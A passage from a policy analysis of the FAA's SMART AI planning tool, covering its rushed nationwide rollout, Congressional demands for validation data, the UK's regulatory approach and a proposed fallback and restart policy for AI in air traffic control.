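On 13 October, House Democrats also asked the GAO for an audit. They feared that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). Hallucination is mainly a problem with language models, so the strength of the second objection depends on which models SMART uses. It would not apply to a conventional traffic forecast, though such a forecast can still be wrong in other ways.

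### SMART: what is public about testing and fallback

The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation around Washington, lasting until 20 December, would come first, but the expansion came after 50 days. Ryan notes that the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

The results the FAA did publish concern efficiency. SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These savings are encouraging, but 180 flights is fewer than four a day. Even if all the reroutes were safe, by the 3/p rule they would show only that fewer than 1 in 60 would be unsafe. The figures leave out how many recommendations staff rejected, how often the forecasts were wrong and whether any sector became overloaded. The rejection rate would be especially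 informative because the FAA's safety argument relies on staff rejecting bad recommendations.

Public information on fallback is equally limited. The fact sheet places SMART alongside existing FAA systems, and the FAA has stated that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. If SMART stopped tomorrow, staff could presumably plan traffic as they did in August. That is a reasonable fallback for a new advisory tool, but the fact sheet does not cover testing or give a procedure for an outage. This way of working will become harder to restore as the new command-centre software comes into use and staff lose practice with the old tools.

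Using SMART to increase capacity could cause trouble sooner. The FAA lists more efficient use of airspace and room for new airlines among the system's benefits. According to Ortutay and Funk, the FAA now closes large rectangular areas around storms, although aircraft could often fly safely through gaps between the storms. SMART is supposed to help planners use those gaps. If a gap closes earlier than predicted, controllers may have to turn several aircraft around in a small space at short notice. A planning error could thus suddenly overload controllers, even though SMART never issued a clearance.

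These risks are much smaller than those of an AI that separates aircraft, and the lawmakers sometimes blur the difference. The FAA's reassurances, though, don't show how accurate SMART's forecasts are. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the system essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers stay in charge, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

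### SMART: where it stood at the end of November

Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen wrote to the FAA again on 24 November, calling SMART "largely untested". *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they had received no substantive evidence of validation before the expansion. They asked the FAA to provide, by 30 November, the validation data and details of the safeguards that would keep air traffic control running during a SMART outage. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

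The letter also cited unproven reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. Such retaliation would weaken the main protection the FAA describes, because a specialist who fears punishment for criticising the system is less likely to reject its recommendations.

SMART therefore remained in nationwide use as an advisory planning tool. The ground stop of 13 November is not evidence against SMART, because a network fault caused it. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country operates a comparable tool, so there is no foreign record to rely on. The FAA may have a thorough safety file that it has not released. Publishing a summary would be an easy way to find out whether outside experts agree with it.

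### The UK's approach

The UK kept Regulation 2017/373 in its own law after leaving the EU, so the Civil Aviation Authority also chooses which changes to review. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Instead, the government has asked existing regulators to apply five general principles, including safety, transparency and accountability. This lets a provider such as NATS work with a single regulator through a familiar process, and lets the regulator adapt quickly. But developers cannot tell from such general principles how much evidence is enough.

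The UK did well to publish a detailed independent review of the 2023 flight-planning failure. A similar document published before launch, even a short one, would have answered many of the questions that Congress put to the FAA.

### A workable fallback policy

A policy for the example sector, which accepts 18 aircraft with AI and 12 without, could fit on two pages. It would begin with a list of triggers that apply without discussion. The AI might stop sending clearances when an aircraft's last measured position is more than 30 seconds old, when the stated uncertainty exceeds 2 miles, or when a controller reports a clearance that would have caused a loss of separation. The supervisor could switch the AI off earlier but could not waive a trigger.

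Any controller could also switch the system off on suspicion, without penalty if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. The loss of capacity that managers may fear would probably be small. For example, if each of 300 controllers needlessly switched it off for half an hour once a year in a centre with 20 sectors open around the clock, it would be off for 150 of about 175,000 sector-hours, or less than 0.1 percent. A provider should still review these cases, because several false suspicions about the same kind of clearance may mean that the display is confusing.

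Keeping the log should take almost no effort during a takeover. Software can record the time, the number of aircraft, the model version and the pending clearances. The controller picks a reason from a short list and adds details after the shift. Rehearsals twice a year would show whether teams can still close the sector within the time used to set the traffic limit. If they can't, the head of operations lowers the limit until they can.

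Rules for restarting the AI should depend on why it stopped. The medium monitor setting causes 280 fallbacks a year, so a two-hour independent review of each would take 560 hours for one sector, mostly spent on false alarms. The provider can limit the full review to wrong outputs and unexplained failures.

| Why the AI stopped | Who may restore it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Late answers or a lost connection, with sound outputs | Supervisor | Normal readings for ten minutes, and an engineer's confirmation of the cause |
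| Traffic or weather outside the design domain | Supervisor and duty engineer | The conditions have passed, or the AI no longer handles the affected flights |
| A faulty update | Head of engineering | Engineers have reinstalled the previous version and tested it |
| A dangerous clearance, or an unknown cause | Head of operations | A reviewer from outside the operations and engineering teams has examined the evidence, and the AI has passed a replay of the event |

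In every case, there should be no more than 12 aircraft when the AI returns, in case it fails again immediately. The controller should also receive a handover, because the AI may plan to change clearances that the controller has just issued. A supervisor should not be able to move a failure into a less strict category to reopen the sector sooner. If the engineer and the supervisor disagree about the cause, the stricter row applies.

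The last page would list what the provider reports to the regulator each month: dangerous clearances, fallbacks, late closures, overrides and failed restarts. The provider and regulator should agree in advance on what happens when a figure is too high. At one dangerous error per 10,000 flight hours, a centre with 20 such sectors would expect about 15 errors a month. If the errors are independent, chance alone would push the total above 25 in fewer than one month in 200. Exceeding an agreed limit of 25 would therefore be a fair reason to withdraw the AI until the provider has explained the rise. An AI that acts without approval would need a far lower limit, and a single dangerous clearance could be enough to return it to making proposals.

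### Too slow or too fast

Supporters of faster approval have good reason to complain about delays. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, says in the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist* that such projects usually take 10 to 20 years and must now take three. The head of the airlines' trade association welcomed SMART as something people had discussed for decades. In Europe, EASA published its second AI roadmap in May 2023 and was still working on draft rules in September 2026. Old equipment also causes harm in the meantime. The November network failure led to cancellations for an estimated 1.5 million passengers.

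Critics of fast deployment can argue that the FAA would have lost little by finishing the evaluation. Waiting the remaining 40 days would have delayed the expansion until 20 December. If each of the 22 centres gained as much as the Washington area did, about 3,200 flights would have missed a saving of 10 minutes each, or about 530 hours of flying time nationwide. The FAA could have used the delay to publish a complete set of results, train more staff and test an outage. Collecting only the same efficiency figures for another 40 days would not have resolved any open questions.

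Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that AI should prove itself "time and time again" before people trust it, and that this will take a while. He is right about AI that issues clearances, given the arithmetic of rare errors. But applying the same standard to a planning tool whose advice people can refuse an hour before a flight leaves would keep useful software out of service for years with little gain in safety. A short, open evaluation is enough to start using such a tool, provided that the FAA does not raise traffic limits based on that evaluation.

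Approval can also be faster without being less rigorous. Regulators can talk to developers before the design is final. Centres that use the same model can pool their test results, as long as each also tests the model on its own traffic. A provider and regulator can agree in advance which small updates need only a standard set of tests, which leaves more time for major changes. Moving from proposing decisions to implementing them automatically should always count as a major change, even if the supplier has not changed the code.
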